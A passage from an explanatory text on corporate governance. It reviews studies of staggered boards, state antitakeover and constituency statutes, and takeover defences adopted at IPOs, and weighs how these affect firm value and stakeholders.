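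Less than two weeks later, Norton's managers agreed to sell the company to the French group Saint-Gobain for more than BTR had offered. The delay won shareholders a better price, as we would expect from Kahan and Rock's argument about selling strategies. But Norton still lost its independence, which the managers' campaign had presented as a matter of national security. The law that kept the directors in their seats did not require them to keep the company independent.

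Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, used the law as a natural experiment. They matched each of 57 Massachusetts companies that had not had a staggered board before the law with two companies that had no staggered board and were incorporated in other states, excluding Delaware. The matched companies were in the same industry sector and similar in age, size and ratio of book value to market value. Before the law, the two groups had almost the same average q, at 1.57 and 1.62. Over the seven years after the law, q at the Massachusetts companies rose by 14.3 per cent relative to the others.

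The gain came from companies that were young or spent heavily on research, where q rose by 17.7 per cent. The other companies showed no measurable gain. Under the new protection, spending on equipment and research also rose by 9.4 per cent, and the number of successful patent applications rose by 10.1 per cent. Patent counts weighted by later citations rose by a third, so the companies do not seem to have just filed more trivial patents.

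These results are impressive for a defence that shareholders never asked for, but the affected companies' share prices fell when the law passed. Daines found this in an earlier study, and the later paper confirms it. Daines and colleagues argue that investors needed time to learn what staggered boards do. From May 1990 to the end of 1997, the Massachusetts companies' shares returned 320 per cent, compared with 281 per cent for the matched companies. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang had also said that investors spent the 1990s learning about takeover defences, and on their account investors learned that defences were harmful. Learning can explain either result, so it does little to support one over the other.

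A bigger concern is that all 57 companies were in the same state. About half were in information technology, so a boom among young technology companies in Massachusetts could have produced the same pattern. Daines and colleagues tested for this by comparing the 57 with Californian companies in the same industries, and the estimate barely changed. They also examined 33 Massachusetts companies that already had staggered boards or dual-class shares, which give some shareholders extra votes. These companies did not gain relative to similar ones elsewhere, which is reassuring, though only ten of them were in information technology.

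Cremers, Litov and Sepe also studied the Massachusetts law, with a less favourable result. They found that Massachusetts companies as a whole gained value, but those the law had newly protected gained no more than the rest. If that is right, something other than the law probably raised their value. Daines and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the comparison companies, which Cremers, Litov and Sepe took from a database of larger businesses. Daines and colleagues consider their own matches better suited to the small, young companies that the law affected. The average newly protected company was younger than 78 per cent of those in the IRRC listings behind the entrenchment index, so even a reliable estimate for this group would be weak evidence about a mature corporation.

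### The Airgas rulings of 2010

Twenty years later, Air Products offered $5 billion in cash for Airgas, and the Airgas board refused. In September 2010 Air Products won the three seats up for election on the nine-member board. It would normally have had to wait a year to contest three more, but it also persuaded shareholders to pass a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, four months away. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw on 8 October, but the Delaware Supreme Court overturned that decision on 23 November.

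Cohen and Wang (2014), in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, used the fact that the rulings mattered more to some companies than to others. Delaware companies must hold an annual meeting in each calendar year. A bylaw like the one at Airgas could cut the wait between meetings from twelve months to four for a company that normally meets in September, but only to ten for one that normally meets in March. Meeting dates mostly depend on when a company's financial year ends, which companies had settled long before anyone thought of this tactic.

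The researchers compared two groups of Delaware-incorporated companies with staggered boards: 77 that met in September or later and 62 that met in March or earlier. If investors thought staggered boards reduced value, shares in the late-meeting companies should have done relatively well after the October ruling and relatively badly after the November one. Over two trading days, the late-meeting companies' abnormal return was 0.60 percentage points higher than the other group's after the October ruling and 0.92 points lower around the November ruling. The average gap across the two events was 0.76 points, or 0.96 after adjusting for differences between industries.

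Cohen and Wang then repeated the calculation for pairs of ordinary trading periods in the first half of 2010. Fewer than one pair in a hundred showed such large movements in both directions. Among companies without staggered boards, the timing of the annual meeting made no significant difference to returns around the rulings.

The gap of about 1 per cent is much smaller than the 17 per cent discount, but it probably understates what investors thought a staggered board cost them. The bylaw shortened the delay but did not remove it, and investors had partly anticipated both rulings. If they had given the October ruling a 50 per cent chance, a true effect of 2 per cent would have moved prices by only 1 per cent.

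The statistical support is weak, however. The combined estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone could produce a gap this large in up to one sample in ten. The late-meeting companies were also smaller and were in industries with more takeovers, so they would have gained most if investors took the October ruling as a sign that Delaware's courts were becoming friendlier to bidders in general. When Cohen and Wang matched companies on such characteristics, the gap stayed at about 1 point, but its significance depended on the matching method.

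Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result depended on a handful of unusual shares. It was no longer statistically significant when they removed a few penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that did not trade on an exchange. In one of their other samples, described in *The Effect of Staggered Boards on Stock Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016), they compared companies with and without staggered boards, because investors might have read the rulings as a signal about staggered boards in general. They again found no significant effect.

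Cohen and Wang (2017) replied in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* that their results remained significant in a wide range of further tests. In a summary of the same title (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), they also point out that most of their critics' estimates had the same sign as their own. The shared sign matters because removing companies from a sample of 139 makes any estimate less precise, which alone can cause a real effect to lose statistical significance.

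The two sides have not agreed on which companies drove the result. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2011), the first version of the study, reported the strongest effects at small companies, among other groups. According to Daines and colleagues, the 2017 reply finds the effect at large companies, such as those worth more than $1 billion. An estimate that shifts from small companies to large ones is a poor guide to where staggered boards do harm. At best, the experiment records what investors believed over a few days. In Massachusetts, investors also reacted negatively at first, but the companies' values later rose.

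### Companies that adopted or dropped a staggered board

In *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2014) re-examined the link between staggered boards and q using data from 1978 to 2011. Many companies adopted staggered boards between 1978 and 1989, and many dropped them between 2005 and 2011. Earlier studies had mostly used data from 1995 to 2002, when few companies did either, so those studies could only compare one company with another. Cremers, Litov and Sepe also found lower values at companies with staggered boards when they compared companies this way. But when they followed the same companies over time, they found that q rose by 3.7 per cent on average after a company adopted a staggered board and fell by as much after a company dropped one.

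Cremers, Litov and Sepe explain the contradiction by arguing that low value leads companies to adopt staggered boards. In an earlier draft (2013), they held each company's earlier q constant, and the gap between companies with and without staggered boards shrank from 0.041 to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant. This test supports their explanation less than it seems to. If a staggered board had lowered a company's value years before, the earlier q would already reflect the harm, and holding it constant would hide most of the effect.

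The size of the gain is also uncertain. The estimate was 6.3 per cent in the 2013 draft and 3.7 per cent in the 2014 draft, for the same years. The direction has been more consistent. The researchers extended the data to 2015 for the final version, summarised in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). They matched each company that changed its board with a similar one that did not, and again found that value rose after adoption and fell after removal.

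The economist Jeremy Stein offered a possible explanation for such a gain in 1988, long before anyone measured it. He modelled how the threat of a takeover can make managers short-sighted. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a research project would reduce this year's profit but raise the company's value to 120 once the results were known. If the managers start it, shareholders can't tell whether profit fell because of the research or because the managers are failing, so the company's market value drops to 80. A bidder then offers 95, and the shareholders accept, giving up a company worth 120. Managers who foresee this will keep the company at 100 by not starting the project, even if they care only about their shareholders. If they also want to keep their jobs, they have a further reason not to start it.

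A staggered board could save the project, because a bidder would need more than a year to win control and the results might be known by then. It would also protect managers whose profits had fallen because they were managing badly. Whether shareholders gain overall depends on how often a company that has a bad year has made a good investment. The Massachusetts results fit the model well, because research increased and the largest gain in q, about 25 per cent, came at innovating companies that Wall Street analysts followed closely.

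Cremers and colleagues put more weight on the commitment that shareholders make when they approve a defence. Even patient shareholders need a way to commit themselves, because they can sell at any time. The gain in value after adoption was larger at companies that spent more on research and had more intangible assets, such as patents.

Stein's model and the commitment explanation both predict larger gains from staggered boards at companies with long projects, so Cremers, Litov and Sepe looked at which investors held the shares to separate the two. If impatient investors were the problem, as in Stein's model, staggered boards should have helped most where short-term institutions owned more of the company, but CLS Blue Sky Blog reports no evidence of that. The association was stronger at companies with large customers or strategic alliances, whose partners may lose money if a new owner changes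 the strategy. The researchers therefore favour the commitment explanation, or bonding, in which a company makes its promises to such partners believable by giving up the means to break them.

Two other results from the 2014 draft do not fit this explanation well. Staggered boards set up in bylaws, which shareholders can repeal at any time, had the same positive link with company value as those set up in charters. The link was also no stronger after a 1985 Delaware ruling approved the poison pill, even though the ruling made staggered boards much more powerful. The researchers treat this as evidence against the entrenchment view, which predicts that stronger protection will do more harm. But a commitment should also be worth more when it is harder to escape. If weak and strong staggered boards are linked to the same gain, something other than the protection may be raising value.

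### Allowing for more differences between companies

Amihud and colleagues tested both sides' results on up to 2,961 companies between 1990 and 2013. Using variables from Bebchuk and Cohen's study, they found that q was about 2 per cent lower at companies with staggered boards, a statistically significant gap but far smaller than 17 per cent. When they controlled for other characteristics, including sales growth, profit margins, debt and how easily investors could trade the shares, the gap narrowed to 1.5 per cent and was no longer significant. It almost disappeared when they also controlled for the other five provisions in the entrenchment index.

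An insignificant result can narrow the range of plausible average effects, though it does not prove that the average is zero. With the fullest set of variables, the figures are consistent with a q from about 3 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. An average effect of 17 per cent in either direction is well outside that range.

The other five provisions were still negatively associated with q, which puzzled Amihud and colleagues because they consider none of the five a serious barrier to a takeover. They suggest that badly run companies may adopt protections that achieve little, which adds to the doubts about whether the entrenchment index measures a cause of low value.

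To check the positive findings, Amihud and colleagues repeated the method of Cremers, Litov and Sepe, which controls for differences between companies that stay constant over time. They found similar results for the full 23-year period. But few companies stay the same for that long, so they split the data into two shorter periods and found no significant effect in either. Shorter periods also contain fewer changes of board structure, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The test therefore shows that the positive result is fragile, without ruling out an effect.

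### Why the signs differ

The main estimates come from different comparisons, covering different companies and years.

| Study | What it compares | Years | Result for staggered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and Cohen | Companies with and without one | 1995–2002 | q about 17% lower |
| Daines and colleagues | Companies that a law protected, and matched companies | 1984–1997 | q 14.3% higher |
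| Cohen and Wang | Companies with late and early annual meetings | 2010 | Shares gain about 1% when protection weakens |
| Cremers and colleagues | The same companies before and after a change | 1978–2011 | q 3.7% higher |
| Amihud and colleagues | Companies with and without one, allowing for more differences | 1990–2013 | No significant effect |

The same data can link staggered boards to either lower or higher company value. Suppose a weak company with a q of 1.00 adopts a staggered board and its q rises to 1.04, while a stronger rival without one stays at 1.50. A researcher who compares the two companies will find that staggered boards are associated with lower value. One who follows the weak company over time will find that adoption is associated with a gain of 4 per cent. Neither result shows that the board affected value, because the company may have adopted it during a slump from which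 it would have recovered anyway. Amihud and colleagues found that staggered boards were more common at companies with slow sales growth, thin margins and poor past returns.

Companies that drop staggered boards are also unusual. In the S&P 500 index of large companies, the number with staggered boards fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020, largely because institutional investors campaigned against them. A project that Bebchuk founded at Harvard Law School targeted 129 of these companies, and 121 of them dropped the provision. Catan and Klausner argued in 2017 that such changes distort the positive findings, because q at large companies was already declining when they dropped their staggered boards. According to Daines and colleagues, Catan and Klausner showed that q was following different trends at companies that dropped the provision and companies that kept it. Removing constant differences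 between companies doesn't solve this problem. If large companies' q falls by 0.2 over a decade for unrelated reasons, and they drop their staggered boards halfway through, the estimated effect of the change will include part of that fall.

Researchers can also miss a real effect by holding the wrong things constant. Suppose a staggered board raises a company's value by encouraging it to spend more on research. A researcher who compares only companies with equal research spending will miss that gain. Catan and Klausner warned against controlling for same-year profits and investment for this reason. Amihud and colleagues used figures from the year before, which reduces the problem. But if a company adopted its staggered board several years earlier, the previous year's research budget may already reflect it.

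Before poison pills spread in the mid-1980s, a bidder could often bypass a staggered board by buying a majority of the shares. Many of the adoptions that Cremers, Litov and Sepe studied date from that period, so part of their evidence concerns a much weaker defense than the one Airgas used.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies. When Daines and colleagues divided the IRRC data, they found that among small, young companies whose shares were hard to trade, those with staggered boards had a q about 11 per cent higher than those without. Among the rest, it was about 3 per cent lower. An average across all companies could therefore be close to zero even if staggered boards affected most of them. But unlike the Massachusetts comparison, this one involves companies that chose whether to stagger their boards.

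Supporters of staggered boards have not accepted Amihud and colleagues' conclusion. *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* (2019), by scholars who had earlier found a positive effect, defends the provision as a temporary limit on shareholder intervention that shareholders generally approve. On this view, the board and shareholders both make the commitment. The Massachusetts law fits that explanation poorly, because shareholders there did not approve the staggered boards and many institutional investors objected. If the gain there was real, a company can benefit from a restriction that its shareholders did not choose.

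However, the shareholders changed after the law. Institutions increased their holdings in the newly protected companies by 4.3 percentage points, and investors who typically hold large, stable stakes accounted for more of those holdings. Those who bought after April 1990 knew about the staggered board and accepted it by buying. The initial fall in price hit investors who already owned shares and had not been given that choice.

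## State laws that shielded managers in the name of stakeholders

Norton's managers won protection from the Massachusetts legislature by warning of layoffs and cuts in research. They appealed to the interests of stakeholders, meaning those other than shareholders whom a company affects, such as employees, suppliers, customers and lenders. Managers elsewhere made the same appeal, and from the 1980s most American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Share prices don't measure whether stakeholders benefited, so researchers have looked at wages, factory closures, patents and the contracts under which boards sold their companies.

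### Two kinds of law

States began restricting takeovers around 1968, when Congress first regulated tender offers. By 1982, 38 states had laws that could delay a bid for weeks or months. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law that year in *Edgar v. MITE*, which effectively ended the others. States then wrote narrower laws that covered only companies incorporated there, and the court upheld one of these in 1987.

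Economists have paid most attention to business combination laws. Under these laws, a buyer that passes a set shareholding without the board's prior consent cannot merge with the company or sell its major assets for three to five years. In the 1980s many hostile buyers borrowed most of the price and repaid their lenders by selling parts of the company. Suppose a buyer borrows 80 to buy a company for 100 and plans to repay 50 at once by selling a division. A three-year delay would add 15 in interest on that 50, at 10 per cent a year. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to win the board's approval first. Karpoff and Wittry count 33 states with such a law, including Delaware, which passed its own in 1988.

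Constituency statutes, which 35 states have, allow a board to weigh the interests of employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and local communities when it makes decisions, such as whether to sell the company. Iowa's statute lets directors conclude that such interests outweigh the financial benefit to shareholders. Tennessee's protects directors from liability if they reject a bid because it would harm employees. These statutes generally permit directors to consider stakeholders but don't require it, and Georgia's adds that no group has a right to be considered. Labour unions nevertheless joined business leaders in supporting the statutes because they hoped to prevent layoffs.

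### What directors might do with their freedom

Legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout gave the best-known argument for trusting directors with this freedom. In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), they described a company as a team whose members contribute things they can't easily take back. An engineer, for example, might spend two years learning to run machines that no other employer uses. Suppose this skill is worth 30 a year to the company, which promises the engineer 15. Once the engineer has learned it, whoever controls the company can refuse to pay, because the skill is worth nothing elsewhere. An engineer who foresees this won't learn the skill, and the company will lose the 30. A contract does little to prevent this if nobody can specify in advance what each person will contribute.

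Blair and Stout argued that shareholders, employees and other contributors solve this problem by handing control to a board that none of them commands. They called directors "mediating hierarchs", who coordinate the team, divide what it produces and settle its disputes. If they are right, protecting the board from shareholders should make employees more willing to invest in the company, and both pay and productivity should rise.

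In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment* (2007), economists Giovanni Cespa and Giacinta Cestone offered a less flattering explanation for managers' generosity. In their model, an inefficient chief executive who might lose the job treats stakeholders and activists well to win their support, and they resist a change of management because a successor might be less generous. Under this theory, benefits go to groups that can help the chief executive stay in office, and they should stop when the chief executive no longer needs that help.

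Higher wages would fit both theories, so telling the theories apart also requires knowing which employees receive the higher wages, whether productivity rises, and how managers who are about to leave treat stakeholders.

### Higher wages and fewer new factories

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used the business combination laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from a takeover. It matched census records on American factories to the accounts of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995. A company incorporated in Delaware comes under Delaware's law even if its factories are in New York. After Delaware passed its law, Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare New York factories owned by Delaware companies with those owned by companies from states that had not just passed one. A boom in New York would raise wages in both groups, so it could not explain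 a difference between them.

The table shows the main results.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | $7.61 | about 1% higher |
| White-collar wages | not given | about 4% higher |
| Factories closed or sold each year | 9% | 2.5 points lower |
| Factories built or bought each year | 6% | 1.9 points lower |
| Return on capital | 21% | 0.8 points lower |
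| Productivity rank within the industry | 50th percentile | 1.3 percentiles lower |

The number of factories, total employment and investment did not change measurably, although managers had been expected to use their freedom to build larger companies. The only sign of expansion was at head offices and similar sites, where employment rose by about a tenth, and this estimate is imprecise. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a "quiet life". Closing a factory means laying off workers and confronting the union, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues. Paying higher wages may also help managers avoid conflict with workers.

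Protecting managers benefited office staff and workers who kept their jobs at old factories. But people the company would otherwise have hired at new factories lost out, and they had no union or colleagues inside the company to speak for them.

The fall in productivity is evidence against Blair and Stout, whose theory predicts a rise. The fall was largest two or more years after a law passed, so it doesn't look like a temporary dip while employees learned new skills. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protecting stakeholders did not "pay for itself". The results don't fit Cespa and Cestone's theory neatly either. It implies that a manager whom the law already protects has less need of allies, so wages should have fallen, or at least stopped rising.

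Some of these estimates are fragile. When the researchers looked only at companies from states that passed a law at some point, the increase in production workers' wages halved and was no longer statistically significant. When they allowed large and small factories to follow different trends, the fall in return on capital almost disappeared. Protected companies had also opened or bought unusually many factories in the year before their law passed, which exaggerates the later fall in openings and purchases. Treating that year separately reduces the estimated fall from 1.9 points to about 1.5.

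*Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* finds that chief executives with more control over their companies paid higher wages, especially to workers with aggressive unions, other top executives and people who worked near headquarters. The effect was weaker when chief executives had a larger financial stake in the company. A referee who divided the proceeds by contribution would have no reason to favour people who work nearby. The pattern suggests that chief executives paid more to make wage bargaining easier and to have better relations with the people around them, though firms with powerful chief executives may differ from others in many ways.

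Protected managers can have an easier life at shareholders' expense only if the company has profit to spare. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, tested this by comparing companies in more and less competitive industries. After business combination laws passed, operating performance fell significantly at companies in industries with little competition, but not at those in competitive ones. Giroud and Mueller also found support for the quiet-life explanation. A company whose rivals keep prices close to costs can't afford idle factories or generous wages for long, whether or not anyone can take it over. The same pressure would also limit a manager who sincerely wanted to spend money on stakeholders. On this evidence, legal protection gives managers real discretion mainly where competition is weak.

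### Which companies the laws affected

All of these results assume that business combination laws made managers much safer. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Karpoff and Wittry argue that many studies misread which companies the laws protected, and when. They count 81 papers that used state takeover laws of this generation to study the effects of protecting managers. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015).

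Massachusetts, for example, passed its business combination law in July 1989, so a typical study would count its companies as unprotected before then and protected afterwards. But one of the early laws, which were very strict, had covered them from 1976 to 1982. In 1987 the state had also passed a control share acquisition law, which takes away a large buyer's votes unless the other shareholders restore them. Some companies had their own defences as well. Cullinane Database Systems had required a supermajority vote since 1982, so the 1989 law may have changed very little for a company like it.

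About 90 per cent of the companies that came under a business combination law had previously been covered by one of the early laws. A study that starts in 1976 and treats the first six years as unprotected therefore misclassifies years when most of these companies were protected. If investment was lower after 1989 than before, it is unclear whether the drop is an effect of more protection or of less.

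Companies also influenced which takeover laws covered them, by lobbying for laws and by opting out of them. At least 46 companies promoted specific takeover laws in 23 states. Executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. In July 1987 Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a $15 million stake in Boeing, and within two weeks the Washington state legislature met in special session and passed a business combination law. About 11 per cent of the companies in a large governance database opted out of at least one state law.

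Karpoff and Wittry then repeated earlier tests on seven outcomes, including return on assets, investment and debt. At first, business combination laws seemed to affect all seven. Once the researchers allowed for other laws, court rulings and lobbying, the effect was no longer statistically significant for four, including return on assets. They found no significant effect on any of the seven at companies that already had their own defences. They did not conclude that protection has no effect, since return on assets was still lower at companies covered by some other laws, such as those that confirmed a board's right to adopt a poison pill. A later paper, *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026), uses these poison pill laws as its natural experiment, on the grounds that they strengthened both existing pills and the ability to adopt one later.

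Many legal scholars consider the business combination laws almost irrelevant, because Delaware boards could already block a hostile bid with a poison pill when the state passed its law. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill can have consequences for directors, so other defences may still matter.

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, re-examined the same seven outcomes because the usual method has a flaw. States passed their laws in different years, so the standard calculation partly compares newly protected companies with companies that an earlier law already covered. Suppose each law raises wages by 1 per cent a year for several years. Indiana passed its law in 1986 and Delaware in 1988. In 1989 wages would rise by 1 per cent in both groups, so comparing them would show no effect of Delaware's law. If wages were rising faster in the Indiana group,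 Delaware's law would appear to lower them. Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect on companies.

Karpoff and Wittry, and Baker, reworked results from company accounts but not Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on wages and factories, which use census data. Those findings may therefore still hold, but they depend on the same laws and a similar comparison. They are best read as a plausible account of how comfortable managers behave, and nobody should rely on the effect sizes.

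### Patents and constituency statutes

The most favourable evidence for Blair and Stout comes from the constituency statutes. In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (2016), Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk compared listed American companies before and after their states passed such a statute. Companies covered by a statute then produced more patents, and other inventors cited each patent more often. Flammer and Kacperczyk argued that employees experiment more when a company takes their interests seriously, because they are less likely to lose their jobs if a project fails. This resembles the example of the engineer, who will invest in a skill only if the company can be trusted not to exploit it.

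However, states often passed several takeover laws together. About a quarter of the companies in Karpoff and Wittry's data were in states that adopted a business combination law and another takeover law in the same bill. A 2013 study by Julian Atanassov linked business combination laws to fewer patents. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for other laws and court rulings, that link disappeared, but they found fewer patents at companies covered by poison pill laws. The estimated effect of any one law therefore depends heavily on how researchers separate it from the effects of the others.

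The rise in patents also doesn't show whether directors gave employees anything. A statute might encourage research simply by making managers feel safer, as Stein's model would predict. To find out what directors did for employees, we need to look at decisions where the two sides' interests clearly diverged.

### What leaders obtained in 110 buyouts

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) looked directly at the decisions directors made under constituency statutes. In 2019, the chief executives of more than 180 large American companies had promised to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders. The researchers saw the statutes as a test of such promises, because the statutes had freed directors to consider stakeholders' interests decades before.

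They studied sales to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim for high financial returns. Employees have good reason to worry about these sales. One study the researchers cite found that employment at listed companies fell by 13 per cent over the two years after a private equity buyout, relative to similar companies. Directors who cared about employees should therefore have asked for safeguards. The sample included every such purchase between 2000 and 2019 of a sizeable listed company incorporated in a state with a constituency statute, excluding states, such as Georgia, where companies must opt in. This gave 110 purchases in 17 states. The researchers read the documents for each purchase to see who received what.

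Shareholders received substantial premiums over the earlier share price. Executives and directors gained on their own shares, and many also secured extra payments. Executives often obtained commitments that they would keep their jobs after the sale. Directors had usually bargained hard over the terms, so they were able to make demands.

Employees received almost nothing. The vast majority of deals did not restrict layoffs, and in the few that did, the contract gave employees no right to enforce the restriction. Agenda (2020) reported a figure of 95 per cent for deals without a restriction, based on an early version of the study. Customers, suppliers, creditors and local communities generally did no better. A few buyers promised to keep a headquarters in place or to continue local investment or charitable giving, but the promises were vague and the beneficiaries had no right to enforce them.

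The researchers also followed the ten largest deals and found that six were followed by layoffs, a headquarters move or both. The documents sent to shareholders of the food company Heinz called Pittsburgh the global home of the brand. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Some of the other cases are weaker evidence. The eye-care company Bausch & Lomb cut 400 jobs six years after its sale, and by then the cuts could have had many other causes.

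The study has no comparison group of deals in states without a statute, but this doesn't undermine its main conclusion. If directors obtained almost no protection for stakeholders where a statute applied, the statute can't have produced much.

A sample of completed sales would miss any protection the statutes gave by leading boards to reject harmful bids. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita argue, however, that a board could usually do better by selling with safeguards. Suppose a buyer offers 130 for a company worth 100 and expects to save 6 through layoffs that would cost employees 10. The board could accept 124 in return for a ban on layoffs. Shareholders would still gain 24, and employees would avoid a loss of 10. If boards had often worried about employees, some of the 110 contracts should contain similar terms.

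The example also shows why boards don't make such deals. A chief executive with 2 per cent of the shares would give up 0.12 to obtain the ban and personally gain nothing. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that leaders' pay and careers give them little reason to help stakeholders beyond what also benefits shareholders. They warned that wider discretion would make leaders less accountable and weaken the pressure for laws that protect stakeholders directly.

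Bebchuk and two colleagues considered and rejected four other explanations for their results. Directors might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, since an American Bar Association committee had argued for a narrow reading. They might have feared that courts would follow a Delaware ruling that limited concern for other groups to cases where shareholders also benefit. Shareholders might have refused to approve a lower price. Or directors might have believed that their duty was to shareholders. The last explanation is the hardest to rule out, because directors who sincerely believed this would have neglected employees in the same way, but it doesn't explain why leaders negotiated extra payments for themselves.

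Defenders of stakeholder governance have disputed the wider conclusion. Colin Mayer, an Oxford scholar who sees directors as trustees for everyone with an interest in the company, replied to the 2020 article that the opposition between shareholders and stakeholders is misconceived. He argues that a company should commit itself to a purpose that serves both, rather than just give directors discretion. The evidence from the buyouts does little to refute that proposal, because the constituency statutes did not commit companies to anything.

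A sale is also unusual because many of the leaders were about to give up control, so they had little reason to care about their reputation with employees. The researchers found similar results in sales to other companies in the same line of business, so the problem was not limited to private equity. But sales can't show how directors treat employees in an ordinary year, when they will have to keep working with them. Directors may be better at the referee's role Blair and Stout describe under those conditions.

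Even so, the buyouts fit Cespa and Cestone's theory better. A chief executive who has agreed to sell no longer needs employees as allies against a takeover, and in these deals employees got almost nothing. The higher wages in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study also went to people whose cooperation made managers' jobs easier, although those managers were already safe from takeovers. In both cases, stakeholders seem to have benefited only as far as it suited managers.

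Cespa and Cestone proposed giving stakeholders explicit protection that would continue under a new chief executive. Incumbents could then no longer offer stakeholders good treatment in exchange for support. In their model, inefficient incumbents would lose their jobs more often and company value would rise. The constituency statutes instead left the treatment of stakeholders to whoever was in office.

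## Takeover defences as promises by companies going public

Legislators wrote the state takeover laws, but a company's own defences usually date from its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The founders and early backers settle the charter and bylaws before that sale, and buyers can read both before deciding what to pay. On Jensen and Meckling's argument, buyers who expect a defence to lower the company's value will offer less for the shares, so the sellers bear the loss. Sellers should therefore leave out any defence that does more harm than good.

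Yet more than nine in ten newly public companies had at least one defence in the data that Karpoff and Wittry report. Daines and Klausner (2001), in *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?*, had already pointed out a tension between two widely held views, that defences reduce value and that companies going public choose the terms that maximise it. If both were true, charters should contain few defences, but defences were common. They were no less common at companies backed by venture capital or buyout funds, which make their money by selling companies and lose money when the price is low. Daines and Klausner also tested two theories of how defences might make a company more efficient, and neither explained which companies had them.

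### Managers who pass on the cost

Field and Karpoff (2002), in *Takeover Defenses of IPO Firms*, argued that the managers who choose the defences do not bear most of the cost. Managers tended to adopt defences when they were highly paid, owned few shares and faced weak oversight from other shareholders. Jensen and Meckling's founder owned the whole company before the sale and so bore the full cost. But if a manager owns 5 per cent and defences lower the company's value from 100 to 96, the manager loses 0.2 and the other original owners lose 3.8. A manager who values a safer job at 1 will want the defences, even though the owners as a group lose 4.

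Field and Karpoff also tested whether defences help a company hold out for a better offer, as in Kahan and Rock's selling strategy. Companies with a defence were less likely to be acquired later, and those that were acquired did not receive higher premiums. The defences seem to have prevented sales of these companies without improving the price.

The offering is a good moment for managers to obtain protection. Bebchuk noted in 2003 that shareholders of listed companies systematically reject the strong defences that companies adopt when they go public. *Bucking the Trend* (Field and Lowry, 2020) describes managers who put protection in place while they still can. These managers gain if the private benefits are worth more to them than the fall in the company's valuation. The protection matters most in the following years, when managers tend to own a smaller part of the company. As another possible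 explanation for these defences, Bebchuk suggests that investors may give the charter limited attention. A defence that buyers don't notice doesn't lower the price the sellers receive for their shares.

This account does not explain well why venture capital funds accept takeover defences. A fund with a large stake would bear much of the loss of 3.8 in the example and could usually refuse the defences. Either these funds overlook the loss, or they expect it to be small, or some defences raise the share price.

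Schwartz (2015), in *Corporate Legacy*, suggests another motive: founders want their company to outlive them. Such a founder might knowingly accept a lower price, but this motive doesn't explain why a venture capital fund would agree.

### Promises that a buyer can break

In 1988 economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers offered a reason why a defence might raise the price. *Discipline or Disruption?* (Cen, Dasgupta and Sen, 2016) summarises their argument that companies depend on unwritten promises to employees, suppliers and others, and that a hostile buyer can profit by breaking them, for example by laying off workers, renegotiating their wages or selling assets. Shareholders gain from this once, but people who expect it will, like Blair and Stout's engineer, stop investing in anything useful to only one company.

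Suppose a manufacturer asks a supplier to spend 10 on equipment that can only make parts for that manufacturer. The manufacturer promises informally to keep buying at a good price, which would earn the supplier 15. After a takeover, the new owner could insist on a lower price because the supplier has no other buyer, and the supplier would earn only 6. If the supplier puts the risk of a takeover at 60 per cent, it expects to earn 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6, which is less than the equipment costs, so it refuses. If a defence cuts the risk to 20 per cent, the supplier expects 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 6 = 13.2 and invests. Investing is worthwhile at any risk below about 56 per cent, so a defence can be useful even if it leaves a takeover fairly likely.

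The new owner in this example gains the 9 that the supplier loses. A bidder can pay shareholders a premium out of such gains without running the company any better than the old managers did. So when a board refuses a bid, part of the premium shareholders forgo may be money the bidder would have taken from somebody else.

This is the bonding explanation that Cremers, Litov and Sepe favour for staggered boards, applied to takeover defences in general. But a defence does not stop the existing managers from breaking the promise themselves. They can also cancel a poison pill and agree to a sale. The leaders in the 110 buyouts agreed to sales that left employees with almost nothing. A supplier that relies on a takeover defence therefore still depends on the managers it protects to keep the promise.

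A takeover can put customers at as much risk as suppliers. When the British company WPP tried to buy the advertising group Ogilvy in 1989, several of Ogilvy's largest clients objected publicly. An executive at the drinks company Seagram predicted "tremendous disruption". When Oracle tried to buy the software makers PeopleSoft and Siebel, it wanted to combine their products into one, and their customers feared losing support for systems they had already paid for. Cen and colleagues add that a buyer with heavy takeover debt may cut quality or let key employees go. It may also focus mainly on another part of the business and neglect the customer's orders.

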